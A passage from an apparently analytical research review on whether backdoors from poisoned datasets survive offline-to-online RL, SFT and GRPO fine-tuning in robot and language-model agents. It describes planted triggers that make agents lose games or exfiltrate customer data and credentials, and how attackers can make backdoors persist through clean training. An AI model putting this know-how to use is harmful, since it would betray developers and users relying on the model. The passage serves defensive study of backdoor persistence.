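| Policy better than data | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Data better than policy | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 settings and predicted the opposite of the result in only three. It did poorly when the policy and the data were about equal, though most of the differences there were small.

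Discarding the old data does the most harm when the data is better than the policy. Li and colleagues associate this situation with near-expert datasets for tasks that rarely give a reward. In a representative case, training without the old data drove the error on that data above 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps, and the Q-values diverged. When the policy was better than the data, the error peaked near 100 and the Q-values on the old data did not diverge. Developers with an excellent dataset therefore have the strongest reason to keep replaying it, including any poisoned data it contains.

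Resetting the network doesn't rule out a backdoor in these cases, because the replayed data could plant it again, as in RLPD. Replaying the data from reset weights did work better than replaying it from pretrained weights in 13 of the 23 settings where the data was better.

False rewards could even affect the choice of whether to keep the data, since they raise the dataset's recorded return. Suppose a policy and a dataset both have a true return of 0.60, on a scale where zero means no reward. If an attacker gives 10% of the transitions twice the average reward, the dataset's recorded return rises to 0.66. Li and colleagues use a margin of 0.05 to separate the cases, so a developer following their rule could conclude that the data is better than the policy and keep it.

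### Checking old data against new experience

A developer could also keep the dataset and reduce its influence only where it seems wrong. *TRACER* (Zhang and Yang) gives each combination of time, state and action a trust weight. The weight depends on how well the offline data covers that combination, how much its rewards and transitions differ from online experience, and how uncertain that comparison is. The algorithm uses the weight to combine what it has learned from offline and online data, and adds a penalty where corruption seems likely.

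The TRACER paper proves that, for small problems that fit in a table, the bias from shifted offline data shrinks exponentially in regions where the shift is "identifiable". In tests of 17 algorithms and variants on 18 controlled tasks, TRACER had the highest average return and failed in only 2.8% of cases, but it beat the best rival in only six of 15 groups. The rivals were simplified, tabular versions of methods such as ROAD and WSRL, so the results provide little evidence about deep networks.

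An overlay trigger doesn't meet the proof's condition. The agent gets no online reward from the triggered state to compare with the false reward, so it can't identify the shift from experience. The offline data can still cover that state very well, because the attacker supplied plenty of examples.

A stricter rule could exclude every offline transition that online experience hasn't confirmed. That would remove the poisoned data, but it would also remove good data about states the agent hasn't reached yet, where offline data is most useful, because the agent's own experience can't distinguish the two.

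Grouping similar states might help. If an algorithm treated a triggered observation and its clean counterpart as one region, the false reward could conflict with the reward the agent gets for the same action without the trigger. But the agent would have to try that bad action in clean states, which a competent policy rarely does. The algorithm would also give less weight to the clean data from the same region.

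Reachable triggers give the method more evidence, but it still needs repeated visits to the same state and action. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a false reward exceeds the true one by 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true value, the agent would need about eight such visits to detect the difference with 95% confidence, even if the offline average were exact. If one step in 10,000 contains the trigger, the 25 expected encounters could easily fall in 25 different states.

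## Experiments on control and robot policies

No published study appears to have poisoned an offline dataset, trained an agent on it, fine-tuned the agent with a standard offline-to-online algorithm, and measured its response to the trigger throughout the online stage. Such an experiment would directly test whether a backdoor survives.

Existing studies each cover only part of the experiment. Yu, Kang and Zhang poisoned offline data and then trained online, but their attack has no trigger. Wołczyk and colleagues tracked what happened to abilities that agents didn't practise during online fine-tuning, but these were ordinary skills, not backdoors. Chen, Guo and colleagues came closest. They fine-tuned backdoored agents by having them act in a clean environment without the trigger, and the agents' score with the trigger present barely rose, which is evidence that the backdoor survives. But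 the attack they used plants the backdoor by tampering with online training and uses no offline dataset. The agents also kept playing a game they already knew, so they probably had less to relearn than a mediocre offline policy would have had.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run, because Gong and colleagues released their code and datasets, and their tasks come from D4RL, a standard collection of offline reinforcement-learning datasets. For now, most of the evidence on dataset backdoors in control comes from further training on fixed, clean data.

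### Agents that learned when to lose

Wang and colleagues attacked agents in two-player games between simulated robots. Each victim learned by behavioural cloning from a mixture of recorded games. In some games, a competent agent played to win. In the rest, the opponent gave the trigger by standing still for a short time, usually at the start of the game, and the recorded agent switched to a policy trained to lose as quickly as possible. The victim's network has a memory, so it can keep losing after the opponent starts moving again.

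The attacker here is a malicious developer who controls the whole training process, but the backdoor still enters through recorded data. The share of poisoned games was probably much higher than in BAFFLE. In one game, Wang and colleagues measured a winning rate of 44.2% at a 10% poisoning rate and 26.0% at a 40% poisoning rate. In their main experiment, the trigger cut the winning rate in that game to 23.8%, which suggests a poisoning rate of at least 40%.

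To test fine-tuning as a defence, they generated 1,000 normal episodes and trained each victim for 200 epochs (passes over the data). They then played 1,000 games per environment with the trigger.

| Game | Winning rate without trigger, before fine-tuning | With trigger, before | With trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
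| You Shall Not Pass, humanoids | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is effective only to a very limited extent. This seems too harsh for two of the four games. They don't give the winning rate without the trigger after fine-tuning, so the performance drop can only be estimated. If that rate stayed the same, the drop shrank from 52% to 22% for the ants and from 61% to 20% in Sumo. It shrank only from 66% to 52% in You Shall Not Pass, and grew from 79% to 89% for the humanoids in Run to Goal. These changes are too large to be chance variation over 1,000 games, though a second fine-tuning run could have given different results.

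The winning rate also does not capture some of the trigger's effects. In Run to Goal, the triggered humanoid lost 20.8% of games, down from 52.2%, because 69.3% ended in a tie. Wang and colleagues did not show the trigger to clean agents. An opponent that stands still may change the game for any agent, so part of each drop or recovery may be unrelated to the backdoor.

The meaning of the result depends on whether the victims were fine-tuned by imitation or by interaction. The paper doesn't name the loss, but training for hundreds of epochs on 1,000 episodes generated beforehand looks like more behavioural cloning. In any case, the victims did not gather new experience as they learned. The episodes were normal, so nobody deliberately showed the trigger, but an opponent may occasionally have stood still by chance.

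Another 500 epochs changed the winning rates by about 1% or less, which is within the test's chance variation. Wang and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning strengthens the winning policy but cannot make the agent completely forget the losing one, because the trigger "is seldom seen in a normal trajectory". The plateau is consistent with this explanation of why backdoors survive fine-tuning.

Another explanation for the plateau is that the victim probably makes few errors on the same 1,000 games after 200 passes over them. By Zhu and colleagues' small-loss argument, further training would then change it little. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting in the game where the winning rate fell. An online agent keeps producing new games and new errors, so the erosion seen in the first 200 epochs might continue for longer. That early erosion also counts against the strictest version of the survival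 case, because either training without the trigger or a few accidental encounters with it weakened the victim's response.

### Clean data after a poisoned dataset

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned agents that had been backdoored through an offline dataset, the kind of backdoor this report concerns. They had removed 10% of the clean transitions from the dataset to make room for fake ones, and they used the removed transitions, which the poisoned agents had never seen, for fine-tuning. This gave them 200,000 transitions for Hopper, 100,000 each for Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, and 10,000 for the driving task. All other training settings stayed the same. Fine-tuning lasted 50,000 "training epochs" (probably single updates), or 10% of the original training length.

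They measured return before and after fine-tuning with the trigger present on one step in every 20, but not with the 20-step burst. The last column below is an estimate that assumes fine-tuning did not change the return without the trigger.

| Task | Drop before fine-tuning | Change in return with trigger | Estimated drop after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 39.2% | +3.4% | 37% |
| Half-Cheetah | 23.4% | +8.1% | 17% |
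| Walker2D | 29.9% | −0.9% | 31% |
| Carla-Lane | 17.2% | +1.2% | 16% |

After fine-tuning, the performance drop caused by the trigger may have shrunk by about a quarter on Half-Cheetah, but it barely changed on the other three tasks. These figures are averages over nine algorithms, so the drop could have changed more for individual agents.

The result is a little surprising because the earlier gradient calculation predicts that removing the poisoned data weakens the backdoor. That calculation should roughly apply here, since the algorithm is the same and the held-out transitions come from the same source as the clean training data. The small changes suggest that the networks had fitted the clean and poisoned data well enough that little gradient remained to weaken the backdoor.

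This is clean offline fine-tuning. The agents never acted during it, so it can't show whether the triggers survive online fine-tuning. The new data resembled data the agents had already learned from, and the training objective was unchanged, so large errors were unlikely. Online fine-tuning brings new states and sometimes a new algorithm, and both can cause more interference.

An online agent can also try the planted action and observe the outcome, which would directly correct the Q-function's inflated value for that action. Clean recordings can't provide this correction because they don't show what happens after the planted action. A few held-out transitions may nearly match the robot triggers by chance, but they record the action that a reasonable policy took.

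The test is evidence that a backdoor can survive some further training on clean data. It is much weaker evidence that the backdoor would survive an online run, which can be many times longer than 50,000 updates.

### A backdoor that ten clean episodes suppressed

In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite result for clean offline fine-tuning. They attacked Decision Transformers and similar networks, which predict the next action from recent states, past actions and the reward still to be collected. These networks learn to reproduce recorded actions instead of estimating their value, so changing the reward attached to the planted action made almost no difference to the attack.

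In the attack Dai and colleagues study, the attacker alters a finished model so that the trigger produces one specific action. On Half-Cheetah, they fine-tuned a backdoored Decision Transformer on ten clean trajectories. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero in no more than 10% of the original number of training steps, and the model kept its normal performance. Fine-tuning was the most effective of the five defences they tried.

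The robot is the same as in one of Gong and colleagues' tasks and the relative length of fine-tuning is similar, so part of the difference in results may come from how Dai and colleagues measured success. They count an attack as successful only if every component of the robot's action falls within a set tolerance of the planted value at one triggered step, so the attack fails completely if fine-tuning moves a single component just past the tolerance. They report that the action stayed close to the planted one after fine-tuning, and call this a residual effect. They measured the robot's return only without the trigger, so it is unclear how much harm the residual effect could still do.

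How the backdoor was planted may also matter. Gong and colleagues' agents learned the backdoor alongside the task throughout training, while Dai and colleagues added theirs afterwards with a small amount of data, which could make it easier to undo. The test used a single random seed and one target action, so it shows that clean data can suppress a backdoor in a control policy, but not how often it does.

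### Persistence in robot models

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers pretrain them on large datasets, and users then fine-tune them for their own robots and tasks. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared how well several backdoors in such models survive this fine-tuning. Their own backdoor, designed to survive it, uses an everyday object such as a blue mug as its trigger.

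In one experiment, backdoored copies of OpenVLA-7B were fine-tuned on clean demonstrations from four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Afterwards, attack success averaged 31.7% for BadVLA, an earlier backdoor, and 95.3% for a newer one designed to survive fine-tuning. A simpler backdoor that used a fixed visual patch retained only 7.8%.

Zhou and colleagues calculate these percentages from how much the trigger lowers task success compared with a clean model, scaled by how well the backdoored model works without the trigger, rather than as shares of triggered inputs. A backdoored model that has become worse at its task overall can therefore appear to have a stronger backdoor. On one group of tasks, BadVLA scored 22.9%, but the trigger lowered the model's success rate only from 75.5% to 67.8%, a relative drop of 10%. Recalculated as relative drops, the averages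 are about 28% for BadVLA and 97% for the backdoor designed to persist, so the scoring method does not explain the gap between them.

BadVLA was designed for an attacker who can also influence the user's fine-tuning, so a test on purely clean data falls outside its intended conditions. Even so, the backdoor's survival depended heavily on the model. On the same group of tasks, the trigger reduced the success rate by 10% in OpenVLA-7B and by 77% in π0.5, from 89.8% to 20.4%.

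Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference on a real robot arm with three tabletop tasks. After clean fine-tuning, attack success averaged 36.6% for BadVLA and 79.8% for the backdoor designed to persist. These figures are less precise than the simulated ones, because even the clean model completed its tasks only 29.3% of the time.

Persistence therefore varies with both the backdoor and the network that carries it, so a single experiment can't give a general survival rate. The 95.3% figure is also a poor guide to poisoned datasets, because it comes from an attack in which the attacker controls the training of the base model. An attacker who can only alter a dataset can't control how the victim trains on it. The fine-tuning in these comparisons used recorded demonstrations and no reinforcement learning, so the models never learned from the results of their own actions.

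### The studies side by side

The table lists these experiments with the two discussed under online encounters, where backdoored agents did learn by acting. In the fourth column, "no" means nobody deliberately included the trigger, though some triggers could still be matched by chance.

| Study | How the backdoor got in | What followed | Trigger present? | Did the agent act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
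| Wang and colleagues | Imitation of mixed winning and losing games | 1,000 normal episodes, probably more imitation | Seldom | Apparently not | Winning rate with trigger rose in three of four games, then levelled off |
| Gong and colleagues | Poisoned offline dataset | Clean offline fine-tuning | No | No | Return with trigger changed by −0.9% to +8.1% |
| Dai and colleagues | Alteration of a finished model | Clean offline fine-tuning | No | No | Attack success near zero, but actions stayed close to the planted one |
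| Zhou and colleagues, BadVLA | Alteration of a base robot model | Clean demonstrations | No | No | Attack success 31.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues, backdoor built to last | Alteration of a base robot model | Clean demonstrations | No | No | Attack success 95.3% |
| Chen, Guo and colleagues | Tampering with online training | Fine-tuning in a clean environment | No | Yes | Space Invaders score with trigger went from 19 to 21 |
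| Yuan and colleagues, plain PPO | Tampering with online training | Online retraining | Yes, often | Yes | Performance drop shrank in all seven tasks, by widely varying amounts |
| The direct test | Poisoned offline dataset | Offline-to-online fine-tuning | Only by chance | Yes | No published result known |

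## Experiments on language-model agents trained on examples and then by reinforcement learning

Research on language-model agents has come closer to the missing experiment. These agents are language models that call tools to do things such as look up a customer's order, click on a web page or run a command. Developers often train them in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first teaches the model to reproduce recorded examples of the task, much like behavioural cloning. The model then attempts tasks itself, and reinforcement learning adjusts it according to the results. If the recorded examples plant a backdoor, the second stage tests whether training on the model's own behaviour removes it.

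This training only partly resembles offline-to-online training in control. Developers don't replay the SFT examples during reinforcement learning, so the backdoor can reach that stage only through the weights. These methods also have no Q-function, so there is no inflated value for a true reward to correct. In most of these studies, the attacker supplies a finished model and controls how the backdoor gets into it, which gives the attacker more power than someone who can only tamper with a dataset.

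Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at each task, and GRPO compares the reward $r_i$ of each attempt with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Each update makes the choices the model made in attempts with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely, and those it made in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. As in control, the update is an average over these attempts, so if none of them contains the trigger, GRPO can change the model's response to the trigger only through interference.

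### Safety training with a preference reward

The best-known early test is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, in which models insert vulnerabilities into code when a trigger is present. These backdoors remained active after safety training with PPO, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues. The reward came from a preference model, a network that scores how helpful, honest and harmless answers are. Such a reward could directly correct the planted behaviour only if that behaviour occurred during training.

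In one configuration, the models inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after safety training than before. Hubinger and colleagues discuss noise and improved capability as possible reasons. If capability is the reason, a higher attack success rate need not mean a stronger backdoor, because writing working code with a particular flaw takes skill. A model that has become a better programmer may do it more reliably even if the trigger doesn't make it try more often.

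### A poisoned dataset followed by GRPO

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to this report's question. They poisoned a training dataset, trained an agent on it with supervised fine-tuning, continued with online reinforcement learning on clean tasks, and measured the agent's response to the trigger before and after the reinforcement learning stage.

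Their agent handles customer requests for a simulated online shop in the τ-Bench benchmark. The training data consisted of about 4,000 successful conversations generated by a larger model, plus 200 poisoned ones. In each poisoned conversation, a tool's output contains the trigger, a passage resembling an ordinary privacy notice, and the agent responds by sending the customer's data to the attacker's server. It then continues with the customer's request.

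After SFT, Boisvert and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on 200 tasks without the trigger. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

| Stage | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| After poisoned SFT | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After 1 pass of GRPO | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After 2 passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After 3 passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The gain in task success is large compared with the standard error of about 2.6 points on each measurement, so GRPO did change the agent's behaviour. However, it left the backdoor almost unchanged. The final agent did slightly better at the tasks than one trained by SFT on clean data alone, which scored 41.7%.

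Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which doesn't penalize a malicious action when the agent can still complete the task. That is true, but it can't be the whole explanation here, because the trigger never appeared during GRPO. Even a reward that penalized data leaks would have had no triggered leaks to penalize. The result therefore fits the coverage argument at least as well.

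The trigger is ordinary text that an attacker could place on a web page or in a file that the agent reads during training. If it did appear, its effect would depend on the reward. In control tasks, an agent that encounters the trigger takes a bad action, earns less reward and learns from the loss. This agent would leak the data, complete the task and still receive full reward, so encountering the trigger would not by itself correct the agent, and GRPO might even reinforce the leak.

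Whether an outcome reward would penalise a backdoor depends on what the attacker wants the agent to do. In a web-browsing benchmark, Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor that sends the agent to another website. With the trigger present, 69% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. An outcome reward would therefore penalise this behaviour if it appeared in training.

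The main weakness of the GRPO test is that attack success started so close to 100%. A backdoor can lose much of its strength before the rate visibly drops, because the planted action only has to remain more likely than the alternatives. Attack success was already 97% with 100 poisoned examples instead of 200, so GRPO began with a backdoor much stronger than it needed to be for a near-100% rate. GRPO would have been a more sensitive test on a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the same share of poisoned examples, because that model's attack success rate was 47% and could have visibly risen or fallen.

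In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a light reinforcement-learning stage restored a coding agent's ordinary performance without removing its backdoor. In their experiment, however, the attacker ran that stage.

### Clean examples did not always erase the backdoor either

Boisvert and colleagues found that the backdoors also survived further SFT on clean examples, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning is unusually poor at removing them. For the SFT tests, they started from more heavily poisoned models, with 50% poisoned data for the shop agent and 25% for the web-browsing agent. The shop agent's clean data came from other settings: 70 conversations with airline customers and up to 4,930 general examples of tool use. After this training, attack success stayed above 90% on airline tasks and at 100% on web tasks.

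The shop agent's backdoor may have survived because the model changed little. Two passes over 5,000 examples in batches of 32 come to about 310 updates, at a learning rate of only 0.000001. The web result is stronger evidence that backdoors survive, because the learning rate there was 10 to 20 times higher. However, the clean web examples came from the same source as the original training data, with the poison removed. By the small-loss argument of Zhu and colleagues, such familiar examples would have changed the model little.

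### Coding agents through both stages

Zhan and colleagues tracked backdoors through longer training that combined SFT and reinforcement learning. Their agents fix software bugs by reading and editing code and running commands. The trigger is a comment in the code, and the planted action is a command that uploads a file of credentials to the attacker. The attacker plants the backdoor by SFT and releases the model. A developer unaware of the backdoor then trains the model on clean tasks, first by SFT and then by GRPO.

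The attacker paired each example containing the trigger and the planted command with an otherwise identical one that had neither and continued normally. This should teach the model to respond to the trigger itself rather than its surroundings. None of the models issued the planted command on any of the 100 clean test inputs during GRPO.

The developer ran SFT for 3,000 updates on 5,000 successful bug fixes, nearly five passes over the data, and then ran GRPO for 150 updates with four attempts per task. The model received full reward for fixing the bug and partial reward for a change that resembled the correct one. To measure attack success, Zhan and colleagues took 100 partly completed tasks with the trigger inserted at a random point, let the model continue each one once, and counted how often it issued the exact planted command. They measured ordinary skill on the 300 bug reports of SWE-bench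 Lite.

| Model | Attack success after planting | After SFT | After GRPO | Bugs fixed after SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

SFT on clean examples removed most of the backdoor at every model size, and GRPO left the remainder roughly unchanged. Attack success did not rise or fall steadily with size, and three models from two product generations are too few to show a trend.

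Planting the backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model cut the share of bugs it fixed from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the developer's training didn't restore its performance. This is a large caveat to the result, because a developer would probably notice such damage and choose another model. The poisoned shop agents' task success, however, stayed fairly close to that of agents trained on clean data.

The developer can weaken the backdoor further with more SFT, especially on examples the model has not seen. Zhan and colleagues continued training the 7-billion-parameter model on the same 5,000 examples, and attack success fell only from 20% to 17% after another 3,100 updates, then to 16% after 800 more. When they instead switched to 4,871 unseen examples, attack success fell to 2% after 3,100 updates.

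This resembles the plateau in Wang and colleagues' robot games, and suggests that new data can restart the erosion. But the new examples were failed attempts at fixing bugs, and Zhan and colleagues trained on them for longer, so novelty may not be the only cause. Zhan and colleagues also don't show whether the model kept its ordinary skill after learning from failures.

### Strength and gradient compatibility

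Attack success was 100% in all three models after planting, yet the backdoors did not survive equally well. Zhan and colleagues looked for properties of the released model that could predict survival through SFT. They measured strength as

$$S = -\log\left(L_b + \epsilon\right)$$

where $L_b$ is the backdoor loss from the earlier gradient calculation, here the average negative log-probability of the planted command when the trigger is present, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. In the 7-billion-parameter model $S$ was 10.9, so $L_b$ was roughly 0.00002, and the model was almost certain to issue the command. The logarithm separates backdoors that all look perfect when judged by attack success.

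Gradient compatibility is the part of the clean gradient that points along the backdoor gradient:

$$C = \frac{g_b^{\top} g_c}{\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

$C$ has the same sign as the inner product that determines, to first order, whether a clean update strengthens or weakens the backdoor, so a negative $C$ predicts that the backdoor will weaken.

To test strength and compatibility separately, Zhan and colleagues created variants of one backdoored model that differed in one property while the other stayed within a narrow range. They put each variant through the same clean SFT at least twice. When compatibility was close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept an attack success rate of 23% and the strongest kept up to 95%. When strength was nearly constant, at either of two levels, survival generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

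These tests are useful because they vary the suspected cause instead of only measuring it. They isolated that cause only approximately, since changing the weights to alter one property can affect other things. The tests also used an earlier division of the data, in which some of the attacker's clean examples appeared in the developer's training set. An attacker with none of the developer's data would have to estimate compatibility from similar examples.

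The three original models fit the same pattern. All had negative compatibility, which agrees with the earlier calculation that removing poisoned data should initially weaken a backdoor. The 7-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, and it kept the most attack success after SFT.

| Model | Strength | Compatibility | Attack success after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
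| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

An attacker can use these findings to help a backdoor survive fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model prepared in advance to keep its backdoor through later training still had an attack success rate of 76% after both SFT and GRPO.

Zhan and colleagues limit their explanation to SFT and say that it doesn't predict the effects of reinforcement learning. But one could compute the same inner product with a GRPO gradient in place of $g_c$. A value close to zero would better explain why GRPO leaves backdoors intact than any attack success rate could.

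### Does reinforcement learning really preserve backdoors?

Zhan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generally preserves what is left of a backdoor and can amplify it. Their evidence for amplification comes partly from a second test, in which the trigger appears at the first possible point in the task. In that test, the attack success rate for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO.

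With 100 inputs, that is a change from 6 successes to 12. If the two measurements were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times 0.94}{100}+\frac{0.12\times 0.88}{100}} \approx 0.040$$

The rise of 6 points is 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in either direction about 14% of the time. It was also one of 12 comparisons, which covered three model sizes, two trigger positions, and both ordinary and prepared backdoors. Attack success changed by two points or less in ten of the 12.

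Both measurements used the same 100 inputs, so they weren't independent. This can make a small change more convincing or leave it just as doubtful, depending on which inputs changed. If the six original successes remained and six new ones joined them, the probability of a change this lopsided by chance would be about 3%. If three of the originals disappeared and nine new ones appeared, it would be about 15%. Zhan and colleagues don't report which inputs changed, and they say it is unresolved whether the increases are reproducible.

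In the earlier data split, the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success with the trigger in the first position rose from 51% to 70% during GRPO. That rise is 2.8 standard errors under the same assumption of independence, which makes it harder to dismiss as noise. With the trigger at a random position, attack success rose only from 41% to 44%. So GRPO may strengthen the response to a trigger that never appears during GRPO, in some contexts. But this was apparently a single GRPO run, and another could have given a different result.

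The rise could also come from a general improvement in tool use. An attack counts as successful only if the model issues the exact command in the correct tool-call format. GRPO rewards finished bug fixes, which require well-formed tool calls, so the model may have become better at issuing commands in general, including the planted one. This would be the improved-capability explanation that Hubinger and colleagues considered. Measuring the planted command's probability directly, before and after GRPO, would help to distinguish this explanation from a stronger backdoor.

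The evidence for preservation is stronger than the evidence for amplification, but it is also limited by small samples. A rate of 20% in each of two separate 100-input tests is compatible with a true change of about 11 points in either direction. Pooling the three models is more informative. With ordinary backdoors and the trigger at a random position, they responded to 35 of 300 inputs both before and after GRPO, so GRPO probably did not, on average, halve the response rate that remained after SFT.

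It may not have had much opportunity to. Adam-type optimisers move each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, or less, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates gives a rough limit on how far a weight can travel:

| Training of the coding agents | Learning rate | Updates | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean SFT | 0.00005 | 3,000 | 0.15 |
| GRPO | 0.0000005 at most | 150 | 0.000075 at most |

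By this measure, SFT could move the weights 2,000 times as far as GRPO. The GRPO stage also had no weight decay and included a small penalty for moving away from a reference model. Both choices make GRPO less likely to erode the backdoor.

The agents' ordinary skill barely changed either. The 7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary backdoor fixed 20 of 300 bugs before GRPO and 27 after, a difference of about one standard error. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no change, and the 30-billion-parameter model got slightly worse. GRPO may therefore have changed the policies too little to alter their backdoors.

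The two stages are also hard to compare because GRPO began with only the backdoor behavior that had survived 3,000 SFT updates, and this remainder resisted further SFT too. Another 3,100 SFT updates on the same examples lowered it by only three points, which is within sampling error. At that point in training, continued SFT on the same data was hardly better than GRPO at removing the backdoor. SFT on new data was much better, but the developer's GRPO stage was far too short to match it.

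A fair comparison of clean SFT and reinforcement learning would start both from the same freshly planted backdoor and continue until the agents had learned the clean task equally well. Boisvert and colleagues ran GRPO on a backdoored agent that had received no clean training, and its ten-point improvement shows that it learned something. Their result is therefore better evidence that backdoors survive than the more extensive experiments of Zhan and colleagues. However, they ran GRPO on only one agent, with 200 training tasks, and did not report the learning rate. Clean SFT also failed to remove backdoors in the same paper.

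### Why training on its own outputs may change a model less

If reinforcement learning does turn out to preserve backdoors better than SFT, the reason may be that it causes less forgetting in general. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared forgetting under the two methods. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks such as general knowledge and programming. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, the model trained by GRPO had kept more of its old abilities than the one trained by SFT.

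Unlike SFT, GRPO is on-policy, meaning the model learns from outputs it has just generated. Training therefore mostly shifts probability among outputs it was already likely to produce. SFT trains the model on examples from another source, which may be very unlike its own outputs.

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 50% of the time, gives correct answer A 40% of the time and correct answer B 10%. Throwing away the wrong answers leaves 80% A and 20% B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all fully correct distributions, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original. Its divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69. An SFT dataset that always gives answer B is also fully correct, but its divergence is $\log 10$, or 2.30. They also prove that, under simplifying conditions, policy gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the nearest correct policy that the model can represent.

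Their experiments suggest that this distance predicts forgetting. They measure the distance on inputs from the new task, using the same average KL divergence as the penalty that keeps a policy close to its pretrained version.

In a small image-classification problem, a curve fitted to how far the model moved from the original explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and reinforcement learning, compared with 71% in the language models. SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning when it was trained on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original model's own outputs. The training method seems to matter mainly because it affects how far the model moves.

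*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also identifies on-policy data as the main reason reinforcement learning forgets less. But it reports that SFT on data generated only by the initial model leads to severe forgetting, even though such data should start out close to that model's own behaviour. Using this data may therefore not prevent severe forgetting if the model trains on the same outputs for a long time.

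Like general knowledge, a backdoor is something the model learned earlier and doesn't practise on the new task. If it behaves like an ordinary skill, GRPO would preserve it for the same reason. This would fit most of the results. The bug fixes in the clean SFT data came from outside the model, and training on them eroded the backdoors. The clean web examples resembled what the poisoned agent had already learned, so training on them probably changed it little, and its backdoor survived.

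Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on backdoors. Shenfeld and colleagues measured only ordinary abilities, and neither Boisvert and colleagues nor Zhan and colleagues report how far their agents moved in KL divergence. A test could train copies of one backdoored model by SFT and GRPO, save each copy at several distances from the original, and compare attack success at equal distances. If distance determines how much the backdoor weakens, attack success should be the same for both methods. If it were still higher with GRPO, some other property of reinforcement learning would have to be responsible.

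The relationship between divergence on the new task and forgetting can't be exact for every backdoor. Weight decay on a weight that affects only triggered inputs could remove the backdoor without changing clean behaviour, so the divergence on a clean task would be zero. Divergence can predict forgetting only when the same changes to the network affect both clean and triggered behaviour.

Shenfeld and colleagues' results also weaken the argument from learning rates. They found that the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting rather poorly, since some models forgot a lot after small changes and others forgot little after large ones. The 2,000-fold difference in learning rate between the two stages of the coding agents' training therefore makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that GRPO had little effect on the backdoor.

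The explanation also does not carry over easily to robots and other control agents. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study online algorithms that learn from older, off-policy data, such as soft actor-critic, which trains from a replay buffer. When Wołczyk and colleagues trained a robot arm with soft actor-critic, it completely lost a skill it was not practising. Soft actor-critic might therefore erase backdoors in a robot even if GRPO preserves them in language models.
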